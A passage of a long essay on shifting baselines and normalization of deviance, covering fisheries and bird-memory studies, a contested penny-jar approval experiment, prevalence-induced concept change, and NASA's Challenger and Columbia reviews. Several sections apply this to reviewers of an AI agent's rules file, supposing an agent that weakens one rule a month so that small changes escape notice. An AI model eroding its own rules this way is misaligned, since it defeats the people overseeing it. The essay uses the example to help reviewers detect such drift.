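In a 1995 essay, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that scientists in his field treat the fish stocks they found at the start of their careers as the natural state and measure later losses against it. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and the newcomers take the smaller stocks as their starting point. Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome". A species can decline for a century while each generation sees only its own part of the decline, and scientists may then set recovery targets that are far too low.

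The experiments with photographs and sentences lasted minutes, but Pauly wrote about changes that take decades and about people whose job is to notice them.

Researchers have cited the idea far more often than they have tested it. By June 2021, the essay had 2,471 citations, but only five published studies in conservation had properly tested whether the syndrome exists, according to Jones (2021) in *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*.

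Many of the other studies rely on interviews with people of different ages. In the upper Gulf of California, where fishery resources have fallen by at least 60% in 50 years, younger fishers named about a quarter as many depleted species and fishing sites as older ones did. Soga and Gaston's *Shifting baseline syndrome* describes similar results from Indonesia and Tanzania. But a 25-year-old who names few depleted sites may be accurately describing the few years they have fished. Jones therefore objects that the Gulf interviews mainly show that older fishers had experienced more. To tell whether someone's idea of normal is wrong, researchers also need to know how fish stocks changed.

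### Never knowing and misremembering

In a 2009 paper on evidence for the syndrome, Papworth and colleagues separated two things that Pauly's term can cover. In generational amnesia, newcomers never knew the earlier state, and nobody who did has told them about it. In personal amnesia, people lived through the change but have updated their memory, so they believe things were always as they are now.

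They also set two conditions for calling something a shifting baseline. The animals or plants must really have changed, and what people say about the change must be consistent with biological records. What counts as consistent depends on the kind of amnesia. For generational amnesia, people of all ages must describe the present about equally well, while their accounts of the change differ with age or experience. For personal amnesia, people must describe the present accurately but believe the past was the same, and their age doesn't matter.

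The requirement about the present helps rule out plain ignorance. Someone who thinks sparrows have always been rare may just know little about sparrows. If the same person can say accurately how common sparrows are today, the mistake more likely comes from their baseline.

Papworth and colleagues applied these conditions in a village in Yorkshire, England. Younger residents were less aware than older ones of how the numbers of common birds had changed over the previous 20 years. As Jones points out, the study covered a small area and a short run of bird records, so it could detect only fairly large differences between people. In Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, one of the researchers warns that time can warp both individual and collective memories, and that only long-term independent monitoring can provide a baseline for conservation.

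### What people remember about garden birds

Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*. They surveyed 330 people in southeast England, aged 19 to 81, through an online questionnaire advertised to conservation charities, bird groups and academics. Each person looked at photographs of ten birds, including the house sparrow, the wren and the cuckoo, and ranked the ones they recognized from most to least common, once for the present and once for when they were 18.

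The British Trust for Ornithology, a bird research charity, has census records for these species going back to 1966. The researchers could therefore work out the recorded order in a person's county for both years and measure how well the person's two rankings matched it. A score of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship and −1 is the exact reverse order.

People of all ages did about equally well on the present, but older people did better on the past. The match rose by about 0.007 with each year of age, so a 65-year-old would score about 0.28 higher than an otherwise similar 25-year-old, despite having to think back 47 years instead of seven.

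Jones and colleagues count this as generational amnesia, and it meets the conditions that Papworth and colleagues set. But it fits Pauly's account poorly, because nobody asked the 25-year-olds about the birds of the 1970s.

They were answering about birds from only seven years earlier, within their own lifetimes. They may have made mistakes because they paid little attention to birds at 18, rather than because an older generation hadn't told them anything. The researchers considered whether younger people had grown up with less contact with nature, but found no age difference in how often people experienced nature at the time of the survey.

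Other results also make the age effect look less certain. Older people were no better than younger people at saying which species had become more or less common since they were 18. Jones also ran the comparison in Finland, where the bird records cover fewer years, and on British respondents limited to a similarly short period, and could not detect the age difference in either group. Jones attributes this to the narrower range of ages, which makes any effect of age harder to detect. That may well be right, but the original result still hasn't been successfully repeated in a second country.

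Personal amnesia was rare. Of 199 people who had lived in the region both at 18 and at the time of the survey, and whose local birds had changed, 37 gave the same ranking for both periods. The researchers also required the ranking to match the present records perfectly before calling it personal amnesia, and only four people, or 2% of the 199, met this strict test. Someone who remembered the birds of 1980 as halfway between their true state and today's would not have counted, so we can learn little from the 2% about how often memories shift partway.

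Survey respondents also rated how much conservation attention each species needed. For the house sparrow, whose numbers in England had fallen by 70% since 1977, each extra year of age raised the odds of a higher rating by 3.6%, so a 30-year age difference nearly tripled the odds. The tree pipit showed a similar pattern, but the cuckoo, which had also declined, did not.

A lost baseline could explain why younger people were less worried about sparrows. But older people also tended to give higher scores to the blue tit and the goldfinch, which had both become more common, so older people may have been more concerned about birds in general.

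### People who manage birds for a living

Pauly's hypothesis was about professionals, but the evidence from professionals so far mostly goes against it. Jones and two colleagues interviewed 44 people who manage or monitor birds on nature reserves in England, some of them volunteers. The main analysis used 18 pairs of people who worked on the same reserve. On average, the more experienced member of each pair had first visited the reserve 26 years earlier, and the less experienced member seven years earlier.

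The interviewers asked about three species that had declined nationally (skylarks, marsh tits and nightingales) and three that had increased (blackcaps, nuthatches and buzzards). For each, people said how many pairs they thought lived on the reserve now, how many could live there if staff managed it entirely for that species, and how many the reserve should aim for.

If newcomers had lower baselines, they should have given lower maximums for the declining species and perhaps set lower targets. The researchers found no significant difference between more and less experienced people on any of the three numbers for any of the six species. Experience also had no detectable effect on whether the members of a pair agreed about which species were increasing or declining.

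The one exception was that more experienced people gave the nuthatch a higher priority, perhaps because they remembered when it was scarcer. Ecologists call it a lifting baseline when people forget how bad things used to be and take an improved state for granted.

Eighteen pairs is a small sample. A standard paired test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Jones argues that a bigger study would still find little of practical importance, because the differences between pairs were small compared with the numbers of birds. But Jones estimated those differences from the same 18 pairs, so the argument can't rule out a moderate effect that the sample happened to miss.

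The question about maximums was also hypothetical, so people can agree on how many nightingales a wood could hold but disagree about how many were there in 1990. Some of the more experienced participants were uncomfortable answering it, which may have affected their estimates.

Still, the result fits with other research on professionals. In a study that Jones describes, 54 experts on Florida's coral reefs gave similar baselines whatever their age or diving experience, and only 17% said they relied on their own perceptions over other data when making decisions. In another, about 60% of people who manage protected areas judged the condition of the vegetation accurately, although most used only personal experience. The second study is weaker evidence about baselines because it tested people's knowledge of present conditions.

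Jones suggests that conservation staff keep a common baseline because they train together, set targets together and have access to long-term records. The study didn't test these explanations, and such practices can fail. One participant said, "Things that we think we will remember are never recorded".

### How long unusual weather stays unusual

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) looked at what people chose to mention on Twitter, rather than how they answered a memory survey. They collected 2.18 billion posts by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts that contained weather words and compared the temperature with the county's average for the same week of the year in 1981–1990.

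People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but they posted less if their county had already had several years of similar temperatures. After more than five consecutive years of unusual cold at the same time of year, another cold week drew no extra comment. Comment on unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, although the estimates for heat were less precise.

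From this pattern, the researchers estimated that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier. Their sense of normal therefore behaves like a weighted average that moves forward every year.

Suppose temperatures rise by r degrees a year, and the years in such an average have a mean age of L years. The weather will then seem r × L degrees warmer than normal, however long the warming continues. If r is 0.05 and L is 4, the temperature rises by 4 degrees over 80 years, but the weather still seems only 0.2 degrees too warm.

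Moore and colleagues ran a fuller version of this calculation with 40 climate simulations that assume high emissions through the 21st century. The warming was very large when measured against a fixed average from 1981 to 2010. But temperatures were only slightly above the moving average, and in 26% of years they were below it.

People might stop commenting on extreme temperatures because they have adapted, for example by buying an air conditioner. To check this, the researchers used software to score the mood of posts that contained no weather words. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of similar weather, long after people had stopped commenting on it. People had apparently come to expect the weather without becoming more comfortable in it. Someone who judged the harm by the number of comments would wrongly conclude that the harm had gone away.

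This is good evidence that people stop remarking on a repeated condition, but weaker evidence that they forget what came before. The posts cover less than three years, so the researchers inferred the five-year fade by comparing places with different histories, not by following the same people. People who remember cooler summers, and still think of them as normal, may also stop posting about the heat because they have nothing new to say.

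The results also apply only to weekly average temperatures. Moore and colleagues point out that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to.

### Two reviewers of one file

None of this research involved text, so it applies to an agent's notes only by analogy. A reviewer who takes over a file from a colleague has the generational problem, because they never saw the earlier versions. Someone who has read every version may still have the personal problem, if their memory of the old wording has changed along with the file.

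The generational problem can arise even when every reviewer is careful. In the earlier example of the 30-rule file, the agent weakens a different rule each month, and a reader objects when more than 10% of the rules have changed. If a new reviewer takes over every three months and compares each later version with a saved copy of the one they inherited, each reviewer sees three rules change. That is exactly 10%, so none of them objects. By the end of the year, four reviewers have approved a file in which the agent has weakened 12 rules.

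Suppose one reviewer stays all year but remembers the file only as it was three months earlier. That person never sees more than three changes either. The two situations produce the same approvals, so no one can tell from them which problem a team has.

A short quiz could separate them. Before opening the file, the reviewer says from memory how a rule reads now and how it read in January. If the agent changed "always" to "usually" in March, the answers might look like this:

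| Reviewer | Wording now | Wording in January |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the old version | "usually" | Doesn't know |
| Memory has moved with the file | "usually" | "usually" |
| Hasn't registered the change | "always" | "always" |
| Remembers the change | "usually" | "always" |

The third reviewer is like some people in the garden bird survey, who gave the same ranking for both periods, and that ranking matched the old records better than the present ones. The fourth reviewer has kept the baseline, so if they didn't object, they must have found the change acceptable.

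Field studies offer better evidence for generational amnesia than for personal amnesia. Several have found differences between older and younger people, though the garden bird result is less direct than it first appears. Only four of 199 people showed personal amnesia, and Jones concludes that it affects individuals more than whole populations. Laboratory evidence supports personal amnesia more strongly, since Hollingworth and Henderson's viewers came to mistake a rotated scene for the original within minutes. But those viewers saw dozens of slightly different views in quick succession, while a monthly reviewer sees one new version and then has weeks to forget it.

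The generational problem also applies to text, because a new reviewer cannot remember versions of a file they never read. They may or may not find out what it used to say. The reserve staff give some reason for optimism, since newcomers who work alongside experienced colleagues and have good records may end up with much the same baseline as those colleagues. A person who inherits an agent's file with no handover and no saved versions has neither advantage.

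The figure of two to eight years shouldn't be applied to notes, because the Twitter data can't separate the effect of elapsed time from the effect of repeated encounters. Late March comes once a year, so eight years of weather contain only eight late Marches. If the number of encounters matters, someone who reads a file every month could get used to a new wording in well under a year, but if elapsed time matters, it could take much longer.

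A person can save an exact copy of a file, unlike a fish stock, but the saved record has to start early enough. Soga and Gaston report that most European wildlife monitoring programs began late in the 20th century, when human impacts had already reached more than half of their present size. If a reviewer of the 30-rule file saves the first copy at the end of June, the agent will already have weakened six of the rules.

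## Approvers who accept a little more each time

A reader who remembers exactly what a file used to say can still let it drift by deciding each time that the latest change is small enough to accept. The most direct experimental test of this comes from a paper that one of its two authors no longer stands by. Better evidence suggests that people's standards do change, but can become stricter as well as looser.

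### Pennies in a jar

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked people to approve or reject estimates of how much money was in photographed jars of pennies. The jars always held about $10. To approve an estimate, participants signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. They didn't know whether an estimate came from another participant or from the experimenter, but in the 16 rounds that counted, it always came from the experimenter.

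For one group, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. For the other group, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. From then on, both groups saw the same estimates, so they should have approved them equally often unless the earlier rounds had affected their judgment.

In the first study, approvers earned 4% of every estimate they approved and nothing for those they rejected. The computer checked one decision in ten at random, and approvers lost $5 if the check found they had accepted an estimate that was more than 10% off. Gino and Bazerman wanted to imitate the incentives of an auditor, who has a financial reason to please the client but risks a penalty for being too lenient.

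| Study | People | Approvers' pay | $14 estimates approved after a gradual rise | After a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 4% of approved estimates, possible $5 penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Same as Study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first half | 73 | Same as Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct decision | 19% | 3% |

The rates cover rounds 11 to 16, except in Study 2, where people stopped approving estimates after round 12.

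Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents, while the risk of a penalty cost 50 cents on average. Someone who knew the estimate was false would still gain about 6 cents on average by approving it, so we can't tell from Study 1 whether the approvers believed the estimates they approved.

### Did the approvers know?

Gino and Bazerman argued that at least part of the effect happened without people's awareness. In Study 2, participants estimated the jars themselves in the last four rounds, and earned money only if they came within 10% of the true amount. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for those who had seen the jump. The gradual rise had apparently raised their idea of what a jar held, but not by much. An estimate of $14 is about 26% above $11.14, so someone with that average belief should still have rejected it.

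Study 3 removed the financial reason to approve for half the participants, and the gap between gradual and sudden changes got smaller but didn't disappear. People who had seen the gradual rise decided faster, in 5.6 seconds instead of 7.4. They also completed fewer word fragments with words related to unethical behavior, such as "fraud" rather than "fruit". Gino and Bazerman concluded that cheating was less on their minds. But people can also decide quickly because they have already settled on a policy, and a sudden jump from $10 to $14 would make almost anyone think of fraud.

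The best evidence for their view is Study 4, because knowingly approving a false estimate cost the approver a dollar. Those who approved false estimates were probably making honest mistakes, but they might still have noticed every increase. Nobody told them how much was in the jars until the experiment was over, and other people's estimates are reasonable evidence about that. Over the first ten rounds, the gradual group saw estimates averaging $11.81, while the other group's averaged about $10. A sensible person could conclude from the rising estimates that the jars held more than they had thought.

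Gino and Bazerman acknowledged that they couldn't distinguish people who failed to notice the change from people who noticed it but didn't think it was unethical. They also acknowledged that some approvers may have been responding consciously to the money.

One result in Study 1 doesn't fit the idea that people miss small steps. Only 26% of the gradual group approved the estimate in round 11, but 61% approved the one in round 12, although the two estimates were a cent apart. The estimate had risen by about 40 cents again in round 11, and round 12 was the first without such a rise. Comparing each estimate with the last could explain the difference, but it would also mean that about three quarters of the group objected to a small step. Alternatively, the photograph in round 11 may have made the jar look emptier.

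### How far to trust the paper

Gino later became a professor at Harvard Business School. In 2021, the researchers behind Data Colada, a blog that examines published research, brought the school allegations of research misconduct against her. Fortune (2023) reports that they claimed to have found manipulated data in at least four places in her work. A committee of three current and former professors at the school investigated for 18 months and concluded that she was responsible for research misconduct, according to Poets&Quants' *Harvard Strips Tenure From HBS Superstar Prof Francesca Gino* (2025). In June 2023, Harvard placed her on leave and asked for the retraction of four articles.

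In May 2025, Harvard's top governing board revoked Gino's tenure and ended her employment (GBH News, *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties with star business professor*, 2025). Gino denies wrongdoing and has sued the university. In November 2026, a judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims, but emphasized that the ruling did not determine whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*, 2026). Gino has asked the judge to reconsider one claim. Harvard's counterclaim, which accuses her of giving the university a falsified dataset in her defense, is still pending.

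*Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling in Harvard Lawsuit* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) dates the papers at issue to 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020. The penny-jar paper is from 2009, so it isn't one of them, and misconduct in other papers wouldn't prove that its data are false.

But the data probably can't be checked. Six of Gino's co-authors, including Bazerman, set up Many Co-Authors, a project that asked her collaborators on 138 papers to report who had gathered and kept the data. For all four penny-jar studies, Bazerman answered that Gino was involved in collecting the data, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he doesn't have what he would need to reproduce the results.

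In February 2025, Bazerman added that he had taken part in a direct replication of "a representative study" from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original results. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. His statement doesn't mention a retraction. It also gives no sample size or approval rates, so we can't tell whether the replication ruled out a small effect or only failed to find a large one. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, re-ran an experiment from a different paper, so their work can't settle whether this effect exists.

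The published paper also contains a statistical slip. The main test in Study 2 lists 200 judgments, but 74 people judging two estimates each would make 148. Treating the percentages as if each group had made exactly 100 judgments produces the published statistic of 24.1. The correct figure would be about 18, which is still highly significant, so the slip doesn't change the conclusion or suggest a more serious problem.

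The data can't be checked, a replication failed, and a co-author has disowned the claims, so the effect is best treated as an open hypothesis. These approval rates shouldn't be used to predict how often a reviewer would accept an agent's edits. The design is still useful. A researcher could replace the jars with an agent's rules, weaken them either slowly or all at once, and see whether reviewers approve the same final version equally often.

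### Bribes and auditors

Other experiments have looked at whether people slide into bad behavior themselves. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017), 86 students played construction executives bidding for a project. According to Jacobs in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, some could first invite a public official to a banquet to gain an advantage, and later offer a private vacation to gain a larger one. Others could offer the vacation right away.

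The odds of offering the vacation were 4.82 times higher in the group that had the option right away than in the gradual group. For example, if 20% of the gradual group had offered it, about 55% of the other group would have. Köbis and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in all four experiments, and neither the size of the payoffs nor people's evaluations of the acts explained it. They suggest that one serious act may be easier to justify than two acts in a row, because each act threatens a person's view of themselves as honest.

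The evidence on people's own conduct is mixed. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people cheated at double the rate when the opportunities to cheat started small and grew. Someone who offers a bribe knows what they are doing, so neither result shows whether a reviewer would notice a gradual change. A reviewer who approves an agent's edit may also feel no threat to their self-image, because the agent made the change.

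A study of auditors is more relevant, since auditors judge other people's work. *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2020) first tested whether financial executives would misreport earnings, with or without a minor rule violation beforehand. It also varied whether the chief financial officer was kind to employees and relaxed about earnings, or the opposite. Auditors then evaluated the executives' decisions under the same conditions.

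The auditors assessed a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a negative tone, but they did not react to the slippery slope. The executives had been willing to misreport under the kind officer with or without a slippery slope, so the officer's tone seems to have been a poor clue. The auditors' lack of reaction to the slope counts against the idea that a history of small violations automatically makes reviewers lenient. But a minor violation followed by a serious one is a much shorter slope than ten rounds of rising estimates, and the auditors didn't have to approve each step.

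### When problems become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) changed how often people encountered a problem, whereas the experiments so far worsened the thing being judged. In their first study, students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. The colors ranged from very purple to very blue.

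Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share stayed at 50% for one group, but for the other it fell in stages to 6% by dot 351. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments had hardly changed. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change: people widen a category to include milder cases as clear cases become rarer.

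| What people judged | People | What the researchers did | Effect on borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 21 | Made blue dots rarer | More called blue |
| Dots | 39 | Also warned people that this would happen | More called blue |
| Dots | 91 | Told some people to stay consistent, and offered some of these a bonus | More called blue |
| Dots | 37 | Made blue dots rarer gradually or all at once | More called blue |
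| Dots | 22 | Made blue dots more common | Fewer called blue |
| Faces | 48 | Made threatening faces rarer | More called threats |
| Research proposals | 84 | Made unethical proposals rarer | More rejected |

Each study also included a group for whom the mix stayed the same. The people counted in the table include these groups.

The bonus was $10 for each of the five most consistent participants. On the researchers' statistical measure, the shift was about 30% smaller with the bonus than with no special instruction, but it was larger than with no special instruction when people were only told to be consistent. So paying people may help a little, but there is no sign that asking them to keep the same standard does.

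The proposals are the closest match to an agent's notes, because people had to read them and judge what they meant. Students acted as members of a research ethics board. At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical, and for one group this fell to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject borderline proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching while telling them it relieves itching.

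People's judgments shifted about as much when the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 6% all at once as when it dropped gradually. The experiment had only 37 people in three groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it doesn't support the idea that standards shift only when change is gradual.

All the participants were Harvard students who made hundreds of judgments in one session. A person who reads notes once a month might forget most of the earlier examples before judging the next ones, so the effect could be much weaker.

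### Which way a standard moves

People who judge each case against other recent cases can become stricter or more lenient. Suppose a reviewer mentally scores every edit an agent makes from 0 for harmless to 10 for dangerous, and rejects any edit more than two points above the recent average. While the average is 4, the reviewer accepts an edit that scores 5. If the agent improves and the average falls to 2, the reviewer rejects the same edit. If the agent gets worse and the average rises to 6, the reviewer accepts an edit that scores 7, which would have been rejected when the average was 4.

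The dot experiments produced both shifts. As blue dots became more common, people stopped calling some borderline dots blue. Similarly, a reviewer who sees more and more weakened rules might stop counting the mild cases as weakened. If the file is improving, the reviewer might instead start objecting to wording they accepted in January.

If this applies to notes, a reader should be more likely to object when one rule weakens and the other 29 stay strict than when all 30 weaken together. A single weak rule looks worse beside strict ones, but if they all weaken, each looks normal beside the others. A reader who doesn't remember last month's version could still catch the single weak rule, but would probably miss the change across all 30.

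The direction may also depend on whether the reader has to find the problem or only classify it. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that many experiments, mostly ones in which people search a picture for a target, show the opposite of the dot result. When targets are rare, people miss a higher proportion of them and become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. Someone checking a long file has to find changes and then judge them, so as bad edits become rarer, they might overlook a higher proportion of them and also object to more of the harmless edits they notice.

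The consequences of objecting can also change a reader's standard. Readers can become more lenient when false alarms cause trouble, but praise for each problem found would give them a reason to count more things as problems. The students judging dots were under little pressure of either kind, so their results can't show how strong these pressures would be at work.

The number of edits a reader objects to is a poor measure of how a file is changing. Someone who objects to two edits every month may be reading a file that has stayed the same, one that has improved while their standard became stricter, or one that has become worse while their standard loosened. To check whether the standard has changed, a colleague could mix some of January's edits into December's without saying which are which. If the reader now accepts edits they rejected in January, their standard has probably loosened.

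## O-rings and foam: how NASA came to accept known damage

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Engineers at NASA and its contractor had been finding heat damage in these joints since 1981 and measuring it to a thousandth of an inch. The flights continued because managers judged the damage acceptable at one review after another.

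The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). When a departure does no harm, it becomes the standard for judging the next one. Researchers who study gradual approval in the laboratory have to guess what approvers were thinking, but NASA's approvers wrote down their reasons, and investigators published them.

### Damage the design ruled out

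Each booster was a stack of steel segments with a nozzle at the bottom. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, one as a backup, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The original standard was therefore no damage.

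Some engineers had doubts before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, pressure bent a joint open instead of pushing it closed as intended. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Thiokol disagreed, and the basic design stayed.

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned it in the readiness reviews for the next flight, the meetings where NASA and its contractors decided whether a shuttle was fit to launch.

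In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once pressure had bent the joint. It changed the joint's classification from Criticality 1R, where the R means there is a backup, to Criticality 1, where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required such systems to survive a failure, so headquarters signed a waiver on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

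After a flight in February 1984, engineers found erosion about 0.04 inches deep in two joints, and this time they analyzed it. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a test ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed at three times the booster's normal pressure. In March, Marshall recommended flying again and accepting that more erosion might occur. The standard had gone from no damage to a limit of 0.090 inches, about 5% below the depth tested.

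Managers then used that decision as a precedent. In January 1985, a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far. Soot got past the primary ring in four joints, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely and that the next flight might have them too, but called the condition acceptable. Its briefing was 18 pages long, but at the headquarters review nine days later, only one page remained, and it didn't mention temperature. That page gave "limited exposure and redundancy" as the reason for accepting the risk and cited the March 1984 review, although NASA had officially stopped counting on that redundancy two years earlier.

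The worst finding came on June 25, 1985, when Thiokol opened a nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum, and had never sealed. The backup ring had held but had eroded by 0.032 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which is supposed to block launches until someone fixes the problem or shows that it won't happen again. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

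Mulloy said the leak test before the flight had used too little pressure, so the putty had hidden a ring that didn't seal. Marshall raised the pressure for later flights. But higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. The Rogers Commission found that nozzle joints were damaged on 12% of flights at the lowest test pressure, 56% at the middle one and 88% at the highest.

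This history is less gradual than people often suggest. The first erosion found in a joint between segments remained the deepest in any such joint until the accident, and some flights had no damage. The failure discovered in June 1985 was a large step that people at both organizations recognized as serious, yet Marshall reported it to headquarters as "closed" only a week later. Managers did, however, widen the range of damage they would accept step by step. They first accepted erosion of the primary ring, then soot getting past that ring and heat reaching the backup, and finally the outright failure of a primary ring.

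### What the reviews said

The Rogers Commission also went through the briefings for each readiness review. The table shows what managers told headquarters at nine of them.

| Headquarters review | Latest damage found | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| March 1982 | 0.053 inches of erosion | No mention |
| March 1984 | About 0.04 inches in two joints | Fly, "accepting possibility" of more |
| September 1984 | 0.046 inches, and the first soot past a primary ring | "Allowable" erosion |
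| February 1985 | Soot in four joints, heat on a backup ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| July 1985 | 0.171 inches, and an eroded backup ring | "Closed" |
| September 1985 | 0.064 inches | "Within experience base" |
| November 1985 | 0.075 inches, and soot in two other joints | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| December 1985 | 0.039 inches, and soot | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| January 15, 1986 | 0.011 inches, and soot | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

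The codes in the last two rows are flight names. On January 15, the engineers may not yet have inspected the boosters from flight 61-C, which had launched three days earlier, so "no anomalies" could have meant that none were known. That explanation doesn't work for December, because a lower-level review had described the damage nine days before.

The January review reported no anomalies and no "Major Problems or Issues". Someone who read only that review would not have learned that a primary ring had failed in April, or that Mulloy had imposed a launch constraint and waived it six times. The commission found no mention of the constraint in any readiness briefing.

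The problem-tracking system would have misled them too. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and a colleague testified that they rejected the request, but staff mistakenly entered the problem as closed on January 23. Challenger launched five days later with no waiver on record.

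The phrase "within experience base" also made it hard to see that the standard was loosening. The 0.075 inches in November was the deepest erosion anyone had found, apart from the 0.171 inches that had led to the launch constraint. It was within experience only because managers had counted that failure as part of their experience. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on a later shuttle accident, likened the experience base to an "elastic waistband". Unlike a waistband, which can shrink again, a standard based on the worst damage accepted so far can only loosen, however many good flights follow.

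On January 27, 1986, the forecast was for a much colder launch than any before. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for at least 53°F. They took even that limit from the January 1985 flight, which had some of the worst damage. Mulloy replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the joints were at about 31°F when Challenger launched.

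During the discussions, managers had compared the temperatures of the flights with damage and found no pattern. The pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

### Foam, and the word "action"

Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank hit the left wing during launch. The damaged wing let in heat when the shuttle returned, and all seven crew members died.

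The original requirements prohibited the critical part of the tank from shedding any debris, except material worn away by normal heating. Foam hit Columbia on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Shuttles continued to return with damaged tiles, with an average of 143 dents, and engineers came to treat the dents as a maintenance job.

The foam that destroyed Columbia came from a ramp covering a fitting near the front of the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced earlier foam losses from the same ramp. NASA normally recorded such a loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, which someone had to fix or show to be harmless before the next launch.

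| Flight | Foam lost | How NASA classified it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Anomaly, closed after tile repairs |
| January 1990 | Part of the ramp | Anomaly, closed after engineers made vent holes in the foam |
| June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Anomaly, closed by one office as an "accepted flight risk" and by another as not a safety issue |
| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Nobody noticed |
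| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Nobody noticed |
| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | "Action" |

In October 2002, the foam tore a hole about four inches wide and three inches deep in the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended calling it an In-Flight Anomaly. Instead, the shuttle program's managers assigned an "action", asking the tank project to find the cause and propose a fix. An anomaly had to be dealt with before the next flight, but an action only needed a due date. The managers chose December 5, although the next launch was scheduled for November 10, and later postponed the due date until after Columbia's flight.

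At the review for the November launch, the manager of the tank project presented slides on why it was safe to fly. The slides described foam loss as never having been a "Safety of Flight" issue and wrongly stated that the ramp's design hadn't changed. They also cited 112 flights without dangerous damage from foam, three of which were known to have lost foam from the ramp.

Of the 112 flights, only the three that lost ramp foam give much evidence about what ramp foam can do, so the total is less reassuring than it sounds. Even if each such loss had a 63% chance of destroying the shuttle, all three flights would still land safely about one time in 20. The evidence in the slides therefore couldn't rule out a risk far higher than anyone would accept.

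The reviewers questioned part of this reasoning and called foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", which admitted that it could be dangerous. But they didn't require a fix. Foam wasn't on the agenda for Columbia's own review, because the problem was classed as an "action" and the rules didn't require anyone to discuss actions.

Two of the foam losses in the table were failures of attention, since nobody noticed them until the board asked NASA to search its old pictures. The other losses and the O-ring damage differ from the changes that people miss in photographs, because engineers found and measured the damage and knew what the design allowed, and their organizations accepted it.

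People further up often had no baseline for judging the damage. John Young, who headed NASA's astronaut office, called the O-ring joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". The same records therefore led the people who wrote the long briefings to accept the damage as normal, and left many who received the short ones unaware that there was anything to object to.

### Misconduct, or people doing their jobs?

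The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision-making process. It found that managers failed to pass on warnings, didn't analyze their own flight history and were under pressure to meet a launch schedule that NASA had set without enough resources. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the flights to Russian roulette, in which each survival made the next shot seem safer.

Vaughan started out with a similar view. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that she expected to find managers breaking rules and taking calculated gambles. In the archives, she instead found that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure for making decisions. She also concluded that a member of the commission had misunderstood the technical language of a manager he was questioning.

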